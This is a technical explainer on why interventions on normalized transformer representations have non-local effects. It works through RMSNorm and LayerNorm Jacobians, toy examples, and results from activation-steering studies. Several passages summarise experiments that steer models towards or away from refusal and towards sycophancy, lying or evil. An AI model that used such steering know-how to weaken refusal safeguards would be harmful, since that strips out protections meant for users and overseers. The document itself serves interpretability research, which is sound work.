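# Why interventions on normalized representations have non-local effects, and how to measure them

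## How normalization lets a change in one place alter the rest

A transformer language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each of them. Two kinds of block then work on these vectors in turn. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's vector by itself. Every block adds its output to the vector already there. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. A *write* is any vector that a block, or an experimenter, adds to it. At any depth, then, the state of a token is a plain sum, starting from the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token:

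state = embedding + attention writes so far + MLP writes so far

Much of the research on how these models work and how to control them consists of changing that sum and observing the effect. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the stream, scaled by a coefficient called the steering strength, to push the model towards some behaviour. *Ablation* removes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *Direct logit attribution* leaves the sum unchanged and splits the logit, the model's score for a possible next token, into one term for each write. All these methods rely on the state being a sum of separate writes, which implies that it should be possible to change one write without changing the others.

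Changing one coordinate of the residual stream leaves the stream's other coordinates as they were. It usually does alter the others in the next block's input, because in most models a normalization layer first divides the whole vector by a single number computed from that vector. Changing one coordinate changes this number, which rescales every other nonzero coordinate that the block receives.

### The two normalization layers

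For a state x with d coordinates, the textbook formulas, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives them, are

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r = √(mean of the xᵢ²)

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors that are the same for every input. This section is concerned with the denominators r and σ, which differ for every token at every layer. Implementations add a small constant, around 10⁻⁵, under the root to prevent division by zero. LayerNorm is older than RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use.

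Since r equals the length of x divided by √d, dividing x by r gives √d times the unit vector in the same direction. RMSNorm therefore removes the state's length and keeps its direction. The gain then multiplies each coordinate by a factor that is the same for every input, so it can be absorbed into the weights of the next block. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) does this for attention, so that the attention block receives a point on the unit sphere. A worked example can therefore omit both the gain and the factor √d and use unit vectors.

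### An example with three coordinates

The state (2, 4, 4) has length √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6, so after normalization the next block receives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Adding 5 to the first coordinate changes the state to (7, 4, 4), which has length 9, so the block now receives (7/9, 4/9, 4/9). The second and third normalized coordinates have fallen by a third, from 6/9 to 4/9, although their raw values did not change. The first coordinate's raw value grew by a factof 3.5, but its normalized value grew by a factor of only 2⅓. The ratio between the second and third coordinates does not change, and log-ratio methods build on that.

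The same arithmetic makes two independent changes look as if they interacted. Suppose the other change flips the second coordinate from 4 to −4, which leaves the length unchanged.

| State | Length | What the block reads |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4) | 6 | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
| (7, 4, 4) | 9 | (7/9, 4/9, 4/9) |
| (2, −4, 4) | 6 | (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) |
| (7, −4, 4) | 9 | (7/9, −4/9, 4/9) |

Flipping the sign of the second coordinate alone changes its normalized value from 2/3 to −2/3, a change of −4/3. After the first coordinate has been raised, the same flip changes the value from 4/9 to −4/9, a change of −8/9. Raising the first coordinate alone changes the second's normalized value by −2/9, so the separate effects add up to −14/9, but making both changes produces −10/9. The difference of 4/9 is an interaction effect, and none of it comes from the model's weights. A block that only copied its second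 input would also show it. Holding the denominator at 6, its value before either change, removes the interaction, but the raised first coordinate then has a normalized value of 7/6, which is impossible for a coordinate of a unit vector.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

How strongly does a small write to one coordinate leak into the others? The answer is in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Leave the gain and the small constant aside, so that yᵢ = xᵢ / r and r² = (1/d) Σ xⱼ². Differentiating r² gives ∂r/∂xⱼ = xⱼ / (d r), and the quotient rule then gives

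∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ / r − xᵢxⱼ / (d r³)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise. Because d r² is the squared length of x, one can write the whole matrix with the unit vector x̂ = x/‖x‖ as

J = (1/r) (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the matrix in this form in *Chaos in reason*. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the full version, which includes the gain and the small constant. The gain multiplies the matrix from the left. The constant makes r slightly too large for exact cancellation, so a small part of the change along x̂ remains.

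The factor 1/r divides by the state's size, so the same write has a larger effect where the state is short. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this problem in training the open OLMo 2 models, tracing large gradients in early layers to token embeddings that had become very small. The size of r varies greatly between models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports a mean state length of about 12 in Llama-3-8B, whose states have 4096 coordinates, and about 237 in GPT-2 XL, whose states have 1600. These lengths give an r near 0.19 for Llama-3-8B and near 6 for GPT-2 XL. Before the gain is applied, normalization therefore enlarges a typical small write about fivefold in Llama-3-8B and shrinks it about sixfold in GPT-2 XL. Individual tokens can also be far from the mean. The longest state reported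 for Llama-3-8B had a length of 549, and a write that noticeably moves an average token would have very little effect on it.

The factor I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes the part of a change that lies along the state. For a small write v, the reading changes by (1/r)(v − (x̂·v) x̂). The subtracted term causes the leak, because even if v changes only one coordinate, (x̂·v) x̂ spreads over every coordinate where the state is not zero, in proportion to the state's value there. At (2, 4, 4), in the unit-vector convention, adding a small amount ε to the first coordinate raises its reading by 4ε/27 and lowers each of the other two by ε/27.

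These slopes are calculated at one point, so extrapolating from them is inaccurate for larger changes. For the write of 5 in the example, extrapolating gives a first coordinate of 29/27, which is more than the length of a unit vector. The true value is 21/27. For each of the other coordinates, extrapolating gives 13/27, while the true value is 12/27.

The formula also shows when the leak is negligible. If v is orthogonal to the state, x̂·v is zero and the denominator changes only through the squared length of v. An orthogonal write one tenth as long as the state lengthens it by half a percent, which would be detectable in few experiments. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so small random writes are close to local. The rest of the vector changes much only when the write is large or aligned with the state, and steering at high strength is the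 extreme case.

The projection can matter for an intervention even when it barely affects the rank of a gradient. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) examines how many independent directions a gradient keeps on its way through a deep, untrained network. In one experiment, Everett stopped the gradient at the denominator, which left the network's outputs unchanged but removed the x̂x̂ᵀ term from the derivative, making it a plain multiple of the identity. The gradients lost directions exactly as before, and the projection accounted for at most 0.4% of the full rank, which is one direction in a network 256 wide. But experimenters do not sample directions evenly. Someone who steers along a vector that overlaps with the state, or who removes a component that makes up much of the state, is working in the direction that the projection deletes.

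### What centering adds

LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it divides. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, the published version of the 2024 paper, describe this geometrically. Let the uniform vector be (1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting the mean of the coordinates is the same as removing the component of x along the uniform vector. LayerNorm therefore drops that component, scales what is left to unit length, multiplies by √d, and only then applies gain and bias. In the Jacobian this appears as a further projection. The derivation in *KiteNorm* (2026) gives, before the gain,

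J = (1/σ) (I − (1/d) 11ᵀ − (1/d) zzᵀ)

where 1 is the uniform vector and z the standardized output. The two removed directions are orthogonal, because z has mean zero.

Centering can have a large effect in three dimensions. The state (2, 4, 4) has mean 10/3, so centering gives (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3), and scaling that to unit length gives roughly (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). If we raise the first coordinate to 7, the mean becomes 5, the centered state becomes (2, −1, −1), and the scaled state becomes roughly (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). The two unedited coordinates have changed sign. The effect is this large mostly because there are so few dimensions; adding 5 to one coordinate out of 4096 shifts the mean by only about a thousandth.

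Centering is also linear, so it cannot create an interaction between two changes; only the division can. But centering does remove the state's component along the uniform vector. Gupta and colleagues point out that gain and bias cannot restore this component, since each token has its own mean and these learned vectors are the same for all tokens. So if a model has a LayerNorm before every block and another before its output, a steering vector along the uniform vector has no effect. Under RMSNorm, the same vector would change the length of the state and hence every reading.

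Gupta and colleagues measured how much real states point along the uniform vector, the direction that centering removes. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that the angle between the states and the uniform vector averaged about 90 degrees in six of them. The exception was GPT-2 XL, which averaged 101.5 degrees in the 2024 version of the paper, corresponding to about 4% of the squared length. They also trained GPT-2-style models of 70 million to a billion parameters with each kind of layer and found right angles at every checkpoint, the same result as for randomly chosen vectors. They conclude that centering is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. The angles do show that centering has little to remove, but Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*,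 think it may help training in some other way.

The disagreement hardly matters for interventions, because Guo and colleagues also show that centering can often be moved out of the normalization layer. If each column of a linear layer's weight matrix sums to zero, the layer's output has mean zero for any input. A sum of such outputs also has mean zero, so it is enough to center every branch that feeds the stream. The mean that LayerNorm subtracts is then zero, and its output is exactly the same as RMSNorm's. The conversion makes a model 2 to 12% faster without changing its predictions. The analysis of RMSNorm therefore also applies to LayerNorm, with the centered state as input.

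### Where the layers sit

A denominator can divide the stream, a copy of the stream or a write, depending on where the designers put the layer.

| Placement | Update of the stream | What the denominator divides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | x ← Norm(x + Block(x)) | the stream itself | the original Transformer (2017) |
| Pre-norm | x ← x + Block(Norm(x)) | the copy that the block reads | Llama 3 |
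| Output norm | x ← x + Norm(Block(x)) | the block's write | OLMo 2 |
| Both sides | x ← x + Norm(Block(Norm(x))) | the copy and the write | Gemma 2 |

Pre-norm is the standard design today. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) coined that name for designs that normalize both the input and the output of a block, and they list OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 as examples. However, the formulas in the OLMo 2 report have no norm on the block's input, only on its output and on the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which tokens to draw on. Wherever the norms are placed inside the stack, a final normalization layer comes before the output. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports a final RMSNorm in every architecture it surveys, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo-2.

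In an output-norm model, the non-local effect arises at a block's output instead of its input. The MLP in OLMo 2 reads the raw stream, so a write to one coordinate doesn't change the others it reads. But the outputs of an attention block's heads are summed and then normalized, so the heads share a denominator. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a first attempt to split OLMo's attention output by head, which ignored this, gave parts that added up to 3.05 instead of 1. Applying each layer's gain and denominator to every head's output brought the total to 0.9999. Llama-3.1, a pre-norm model, came to 1.0008 with no correction. The corrected split is exact for the run on which the denominator is measured, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a head, because that would change the denominator for the remaining heads.

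In a pre-norm network, each block reads a normalized copy of the state, while the skip path, the "x +" in the formula, carries the raw state past the block. If the state (2, 4, 4) is doubled to (4, 8, 8), the next block still reads (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and produces the same output. Suppose that output is a write of 5 to the first coordinate. The original stream becomes (7, 4, 4), which the following block reads as (0.78, 0.44, 0.44), while the doubled stream becomes (9, 8, 8), which it reads as (0.62, 0.55, 0.55). The doubling did not affect the first block's output, but it changed the second block's input because it made every later write smaller relative to the state. Jaca and colleagues describe this effect in terms of derivatives, where the skip path preserves the component that the projection removed.

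Every later block therefore divides by a new denominator, computed from a sum that includes the intervention and all the writes that changed in response to it. The denominators also tend to grow with depth. Everett finds that in untrained pre-norm networks, the length of the state grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks, since each block adds an output of similar size in a nearly orthogonal direction. Training makes this growth steeper. In models of 1.5 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues saw the variance of the state rise exponentially with depth under pre-norm, and about linearly with norms before and after each block. A steering vector of fixed length is thus large relative to the state in an early layer and may be small relative to it in a late layer, which is a good reason to report steering strength as a fraction of the state's length.

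### In what sense the stream is linear

People who work with steering vectors often justify them by the linearity of the residual stream. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to this in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asking what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to.

The state is a linear combination of the writes, each with weight 1. But adding a vector v at one layer does not simply add v, or a simple function of v, to the state at a later layer, because every block after the intervention receives a changed input and so writes something different. Hewitt attributes this to the nonlinearity inside the MLP, the normalization layers, and the information that attention brings in from other tokens, with most emphasis on the first two. He adds that even a network with no skip connections is linear in this empty sense, with weight 1 on the last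 layer's output and 0 on all the others. The stream is also not linear in the previous layer, even if the states of all tokens are counted as inputs.

Hewitt also rejects the common description of blocks as reading from and writing to the stream linearly, though part of his case depends on the architecture. He argues that an MLP's write is not linear even in the activations of its own neurons, because a norm follows. His formula applies the norm to the MLP's output, as OLMo 2 does. In a pre-norm model, the MLP's output is added directly to the stream, so the write is exactly a weighted sum of the output matrix's columns (plus a fixed bias in some models), with the neurons' activations as weights. He also argues that those activations depend nonlinearly on the state, through the denominator among other things, which is true regardless of architecture.

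He accepts that adding vectors often works. He suspects that training with skip connections favours functions on which additive changes have orderly effects, and he asks that each method be judged by its own results. There is some evidence of orderly effects for very small changes. Jaca and colleagues perturbed token embeddings in a Qwen-based model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the size of the disturbance in the middle layers grew in proportion to the size of the perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This is expected, because a smooth function is approximately linear over small changes, so the result provides little evidence about steering vectors whose length is comparable to that of the state.

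One linear relation that Hewitt accepts is that the logits are a linear function of the last layer. This is true of the vector after the final normalization. As a function of the stream, however, every logit still contains the factor 1/r, and direct logit attribution can split a logit into a sum of terms only by holding r fixed at its value in the current run. Suppose the second coordinate of the example is the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. In the state (7, 4, 4), that difference is 4/9. Direct logit attribution assigns exactly zero to the write of 5 to the first coordinate, since it adds nothing to the second. But removing that write and recomputing r raises the difference to 6/9.

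## Adding one steering vector at increasing strength

Steering changes a state x to x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. People mostly choose α by trial and error, looking for a value large enough to change the model's behaviour but not so large that it ruins the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a theory of what happens between these extremes. Most of its theorems concern a simplified model with no normalization layer, and a single proposition covers a transformer that has one. In the simplified model, the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, is enough to make a probability rise and then fall as α grows, so this pattern alone does not show that a shared denominator inside the network is responsible.

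### What the softmax does without normalization

Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into disjoint groups of tokens, each standing for a concept. Their example uses lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens of only one concept, and a token is more probable after contexts of its own concept than after any others. Their network, which has no layers, stores a freely adjustable vector for each context and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

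The steering vector is a difference of means: the average vector over contexts of the target concept, minus the average over an equal number of other contexts. Adding α times this vector multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), and the softmax then divides by the new total:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the target contexts minus its average after the others. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. Differentiating gives

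dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − m(α))

where m(α) is the average of M under the steered probabilities. This average rises with α, because its own derivative is a variance, and it climbs from the smallest M in the vocabulary to the largest. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Off-target tokens peak before target tokens do. Only the tokens with the largest M rise throughout, and only those with the smallest fall throughout. The position of each peak also depends on the prompt, so no single α suits all prompts.

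Three made-up tokens show the pattern. Let A, B and C have M = 2, 1 and 0.

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

B's probability peaks at 0.32 near α = 2.25 and then declines, even though steering keeps raising its logit, because A's logit rises faster and the probabilities must sum to one. A's logit minus B's grows by exactly 1 for each unit of α.

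For a whole concept, let F be the total probability of its tokens. Then dF/dα = F(1 − F)(μ_in − μ_out), where μ_in is the average M among the concept's tokens and μ_out is the average among all others. If μ_in − μ_out were constant, this would be the logistic equation and F would follow an S-curve. Because the difference changes with α, the S is stretched unevenly along the α axis. Theorem 3.6 writes the curve with a hyperbolic tangent, but this form constrains it little by itself, since any quantity between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid of its own log-odds. More usefully, μ_in − μ_out is always positive and bounded for the target concept, so the concept's probability always increases with α, from 0 towards 1.

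The text after this theorem mistakenly says that at large steering strength, off-target concepts whose tokens have neither the largest nor the smallest M return to their unsteered probability. The theorem's limit for the *change* in their average probability is minus the original average, so in this model their probability falls to zero. The proof also shows this, since all probability ends up on the tokens with the largest M, or the smallest if α is negative. If B in the table were a concept by itself, its probability would pass its starting value of 0.09 on its way down to zero.

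The last theorem is about cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For small α it increases by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² × (the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts)

The linear term in α is zero because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. Steering in either direction therefore increases the loss. A real model is not exactly at the minimum on the test text, so a slight slope at α = 0 would not refute the theorem. The same derivation shows that the slope at larger α is the average of m(α) − m(0) over contexts. This slope levels off at a positive constant, so the loss in the simplified model eventually grows linearly with α, without limit.

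### The limit that normalization imposes

Proposition 4.1 includes the normalization layers again. It applies to a pre-norm transformer with a final normalization before the output matrix W. Its proof has four steps.

1. Add αv to the stream at some layer. The skip path carries it unchanged to the end, so the final state is x + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks write.
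2. Each of those blocks reads a normalized vector, whose size cannot exceed a fixed bound however large α becomes. A block with bounded input has bounded output, and there are finitely many blocks, so R(α) stays below a bound that does not depend on α.
3. Normalization ignores positive rescaling, so one may divide the final state by α, which gives v + (x + R(α))/α. The second term shrinks to zero, and the normalized state tends to the normalized steering vector, Norm(v). For large negative α it tends to Norm(−v).
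4. Multiplying by W gives limiting logits Norm(±v)Wᵀ. Neither x nor R(α) appears in them, and these were the only terms that carried information about the prompt.

The vector must be nonzero at every token position, and under LayerNorm it must not be parallel to the uniform vector, because centering would remove it. The argument also holds for the OLMo 2 layout, where a norm on each block's output bounds R(α) directly.

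In the three-coordinate example, adding 50 instead of 5 to the first coordinate of (2, 4, 4) makes the next block's input (0.99, 0.08, 0.08), so the other two coordinates are nearly zero.

An output that doesn't depend on the prompt is not enough to identify normalization as the cause, because even in the simplified model, which has no normalization, the token with the largest M ends up with all the probability whatever the prompt was. The logit difference between two tokens is more informative. Without normalization, it is the sum of a prompt term, which stays constant, and a steering term, which grows in proportion to α. With normalization, both terms are divided by the length of the final state, which itself grows like α, so the prompt term shrinks toward zero and the steering term levels off.

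| Quantity at large α | Softmax alone | With a final normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference between two tokens | keeps growing, unless their M is equal | settles at a value fixed by v |
| Prompt's part of that difference | unchanged | shrinks like 1/α |
| Probability of the leading token | tends to 1, if no other ties with it | tends to a value below 1 |
| Cross-entropy | grows in proportion to α | reaches a plateau |

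Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a curve of this kind in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They took pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and one its opposite, and tracked the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It rose linearly at small strengths, then bent and flattened. Fine-tuned weight changes applied at increasing scale gave the same shape. A second score, based on the total probability of the two answers, was highest near zero strength. Xu and colleagues attribute its decline to states that leave the region the model's activations normally occupy, so that later layers decode them badly. Their explanation does not involve normalization, but it is compatible with one that does, since normalization makes some flattening inevitable without determining the strength at which it starts.

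### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts expressing each concept. The contrasting set was either 500 texts expressing the opposite concept or 500 texts that the tested model generated from an empty prompt. They averaged the states over each text, took the difference between the two sets' means at one layer, and added it at every position of a new prompt.

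Most of the plotted token probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. The plotted tokens were the eight most probable at α = 200. Under steering at middle or late layers, most of these tokens fitted the concept, such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, or "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil. Fewer did at early layers. The curves confirm the pattern but don't show whether the softmax or the normalization layers produced it, since a transformer has both.

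In the simplified model, the winning tokens are those with the largest M. In the transformers, this held for steering at the final layer but not, in general, at intermediate layers. A possible reason, based on the proposition, is that at very large α the output matrix acts directly on v, so a vector taken from a middle layer is decoded without the transformations that later blocks would normally apply.

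Support for the S-curve is weaker. The team sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present, counting any related word as a yes. They describe the S-curve prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)", with the worst results at early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. The judge caused some of the misfit. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" spiked early because the judge accepted words like "cold" and "sad", and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the spike. Other curves dipped because the steered model had started to output punctuation.

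Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and levelled off at large strengths. This plateau is the clearest sign of normalization in these experiments, because with the softmax alone the loss should keep growing.

### The dose curve

An α of 200 is a different intervention in each model because state lengths differ between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the added vector's length to a fraction of the current state's length, and sweeps that fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

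Let g be this relative strength, g = ‖αv‖/‖x‖, and suppose v is orthogonal to x. The state and the added vector are then the two short sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the steered state, with length ‖x‖√(1 + g²). The cosine between the steered state and the steering direction is the side along v divided by the hypotenuse:

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Everything that was in the state before reaches the next block multiplied by 1/√(1 + g²).

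| Relative strength g | Rotation of the state | Cosine with v | Factor on the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 84° | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Increasing g from 0 to 1 raises the cosine with v by 0.71, from 1 to 2 by another 0.19, and from 2 to 3 by another 0.05. At low strength, the intervention barely shrinks the rest of the normalized state, because the cosine grows like g while the loss elsewhere grows only like g²/2. Beyond g = 1, extra strength mostly suppresses the state's existing content, including any other steering vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that rescaling the steered state to its old length does not change the next block's normalized input. If the state already has cosine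 c with v, the cosine after steering is (c + g)/√(1 + 2cg + g²).

The curve describes one state at one layer, and using a relative scale does not make two settings equivalent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, both in ordinary chat and inside an agent loop with tools. Such comparisons usually report the ratio of the two effects at one strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Comparing the strengths that produced half the full effect gave a more stable measure. By this measure, Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of its chat strength when run as an agent, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more than in chat. Pinto tested whether differences in state length explain these shifts and rejected that explanation because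 it matched neither their directions nor their sizes.

Proposition 4.1 motivated one of Pinto's safeguards, which is to discard readings taken above a maximum steering strength. That maximum is the strength at which the steering vector separates the two settings no better than random vectors of equal length. In one excluded case, OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response reversed after its text had become incoherent. The shift was +20.4 when estimated from the fitted curve, but −3.6 when estimated from the point where the raw data crossed one half.

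### Steering along a single neuron

The dose curve predicts an angle, and *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) tests whether an angle predicts behaviour. It uses the smallest possible steering vectors, each a column of an MLP's output matrix, along which a single neuron writes. Liu adds multiples of such a column to the stream and looks for two cosines: the trigger, at which the behaviour flips, and the ceiling, at which the text collapses into repetition. Coherent control is possible if the trigger is below the ceiling, and the gap between them is the "control window". Liu concedes that this is close to a definition, so the substantive question is whether one can predict the two thresholds beforehand.

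The measured cosines matched g/√(1 + g²) to two decimals in six architectures. This formula follows from trigonometry when the added vector is orthogonal to the state, so the match mainly confirms that these vectors are close to orthogonal to it. Liu also measured the strength at which the output collapses, defined as the point where the share of distinct word pairs drops below 0.30, using 24 random neurons per model. In seven of eight models, collapse came on average when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the state. In Gemma-3-4B, it came when the vector was 0.31 times as long.

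A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest example of a window. On prompts of the form "a + b =", the model adds until the cosine reaches about 0.3, then multiplies until it collapses near 0.84. A neuron in Qwen3-4B switches English output to Chinese with almost the same thresholds. Ten random neurons from each of these neurons' layers, at matched doses, never caused either switch.

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to a relative strength of g = 0.31, at which the rest of the state still reaches the next block at 95% of its former size. This 5% loss is unlikely to turn addition into multiplication, and the random neurons, which shrank the rest of the state by about as much, did not do so. The change therefore comes from the direction of the write. The cause of collapse is harder to identify. At g = 1.5 the rest of the state retains 55% of its size, which is far from the prompt-free limit of Proposition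 4.1, and Gemma-3 collapses when the rest has lost only about 5%. Liu's explanation is that the length of Gemma-3's state lies almost entirely in one dimension, so a write that is small relative to the whole state can still overwhelm the dimensions that carry the computation. This is plausible but rests on one model. Across all eight models, the correlation between this concentration and the collapse point was 0.67 and not statistically significant.

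Liu made predictions for fifteen held-out neurons that affect refusal before steering with them at increasing strength. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. Liu was right about whether a window existed for eleven of the neurons, but guessing "open" every time would have been right for ten. The model's geometry therefore helps predict where output breaks down but, so far, is of very little help in predicting where behaviour flips. Liu has to measure that trigger or estimate it from similar behaviours.

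In Gemma-3, the effect also depends on where the vector is added. Setting the activation of any of four neurons to values as extreme as ±80 never raised the cosine above 0.19, because this model normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. Adding the same vectors directly to the stream raised the cosine to about 0.9.

### How far behaviour moves before capability drops

A steered model can be damaged even when its text has not collapsed. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. The study tests instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The steering vectors are differences of means. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer by steering effect alone. He then chose the most effective coefficient for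 which the lower confidence bound on the accuracy change stayed within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), and retested that choice, unchanged, on new questions.

| Allowed loss | Cases with any steering, of 56 | Of these, passed both retests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

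The behavioural effects held up well on the held-out questions. Across the 109 distinct interventions, the probability of the intended answer moved by an average of 0.124 on those questions and 0.125 on the ones used for selection. Capability held up less well, although some failures at the 1-point budget may reflect wide confidence intervals more than real damage.

Steering also weakened other abilities. With the settings chosen for a 3-point allowance, perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points, but with only 64 questions, 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. The loss on Wikipedia text rose with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82).

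A growing denominator would produce that correlation, but a longer vector also pushes the state further along the steering direction, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Random vectors of the same length, which would stretch a typical state about as much, barely changed behaviour (between −0.001 and 0.004 in each model), so stretching the state is not what changes the answers. Raj ran these controls on behaviour only, so we don't know whether random vectors reduce capability as much as the steering vector does.

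The behavioural score can also improve while both of the fixed answers it compares become improbable, because it depends only on their logit difference. In free-form writing, which another model graded from 0 to 4, sycophancy still rose with steering, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered in the negative or positive direction.

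## Separating the direction of a steered state from its length

Adding a vector to a state nearly always turns the state towards the vector and changes its length, so Raj's experiment could not separate the two effects. If the vector is g times as long as the state and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the new state is √(1 + 2cg + g²) times as long as the old one. The state therefore gets longer unless it already points far enough away from the vector that c ≤ −g/2.

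The next block's norm removes the change in length from that block's input, but the skip path preserves it, so the change affects how far later writes turn the state. A write of length w at right angles to a state of length R turns that state by arctan(w/R). Suppose a block writes a vector at right angles to the state and 0.3 times as long as the original state. It turns a state of the original length by 17 degrees, a state 20% longer by 14 degrees, and a state twice as long by less than 9 degrees.

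In a pre-norm model, multiplying a token's state y by β leaves the next block's write w unchanged, so the stream becomes βy + w. The next norm removes any overall scale factor, so its output is the same as for y + w/β. The same holds at every later block, so lengthening a state by 20% is exactly equivalent to leaving it alone and shrinking every later write at that token to 83% of its size.

### Where the concept information lies

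*Spherical steering* rotates a state towards the steering vector, instead of adding the vector to it, without changing the state's length. The method is motivated by two assumptions, that a state's direction encodes concepts and that changing its length takes the state out of its normal range and degrades the text. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions on four Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, covering truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB).

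For each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, they trained three linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate positive from negative examples. One used the raw state, one the state scaled to unit length, and one only the length. The raw-state probes reached 66 to 93% accuracy outside Gemma and 58 to 75% in Gemma, and scaling to unit length never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The length-only probes scored between 45 and 58%, close to guessing. However, a linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold, so it would miss a concept that made states either unusually long or unusually short.

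The second assumption fit the measurements less well. At three-quarters of the model's depth, the length of the last prompt token's state had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models and 53% in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's extra normalization layers on block outputs cause the difference. Across all prompt tokens, the coefficient was 126 to 479% in Llama and Qwen, largely because the first token's state is far longer than the rest.

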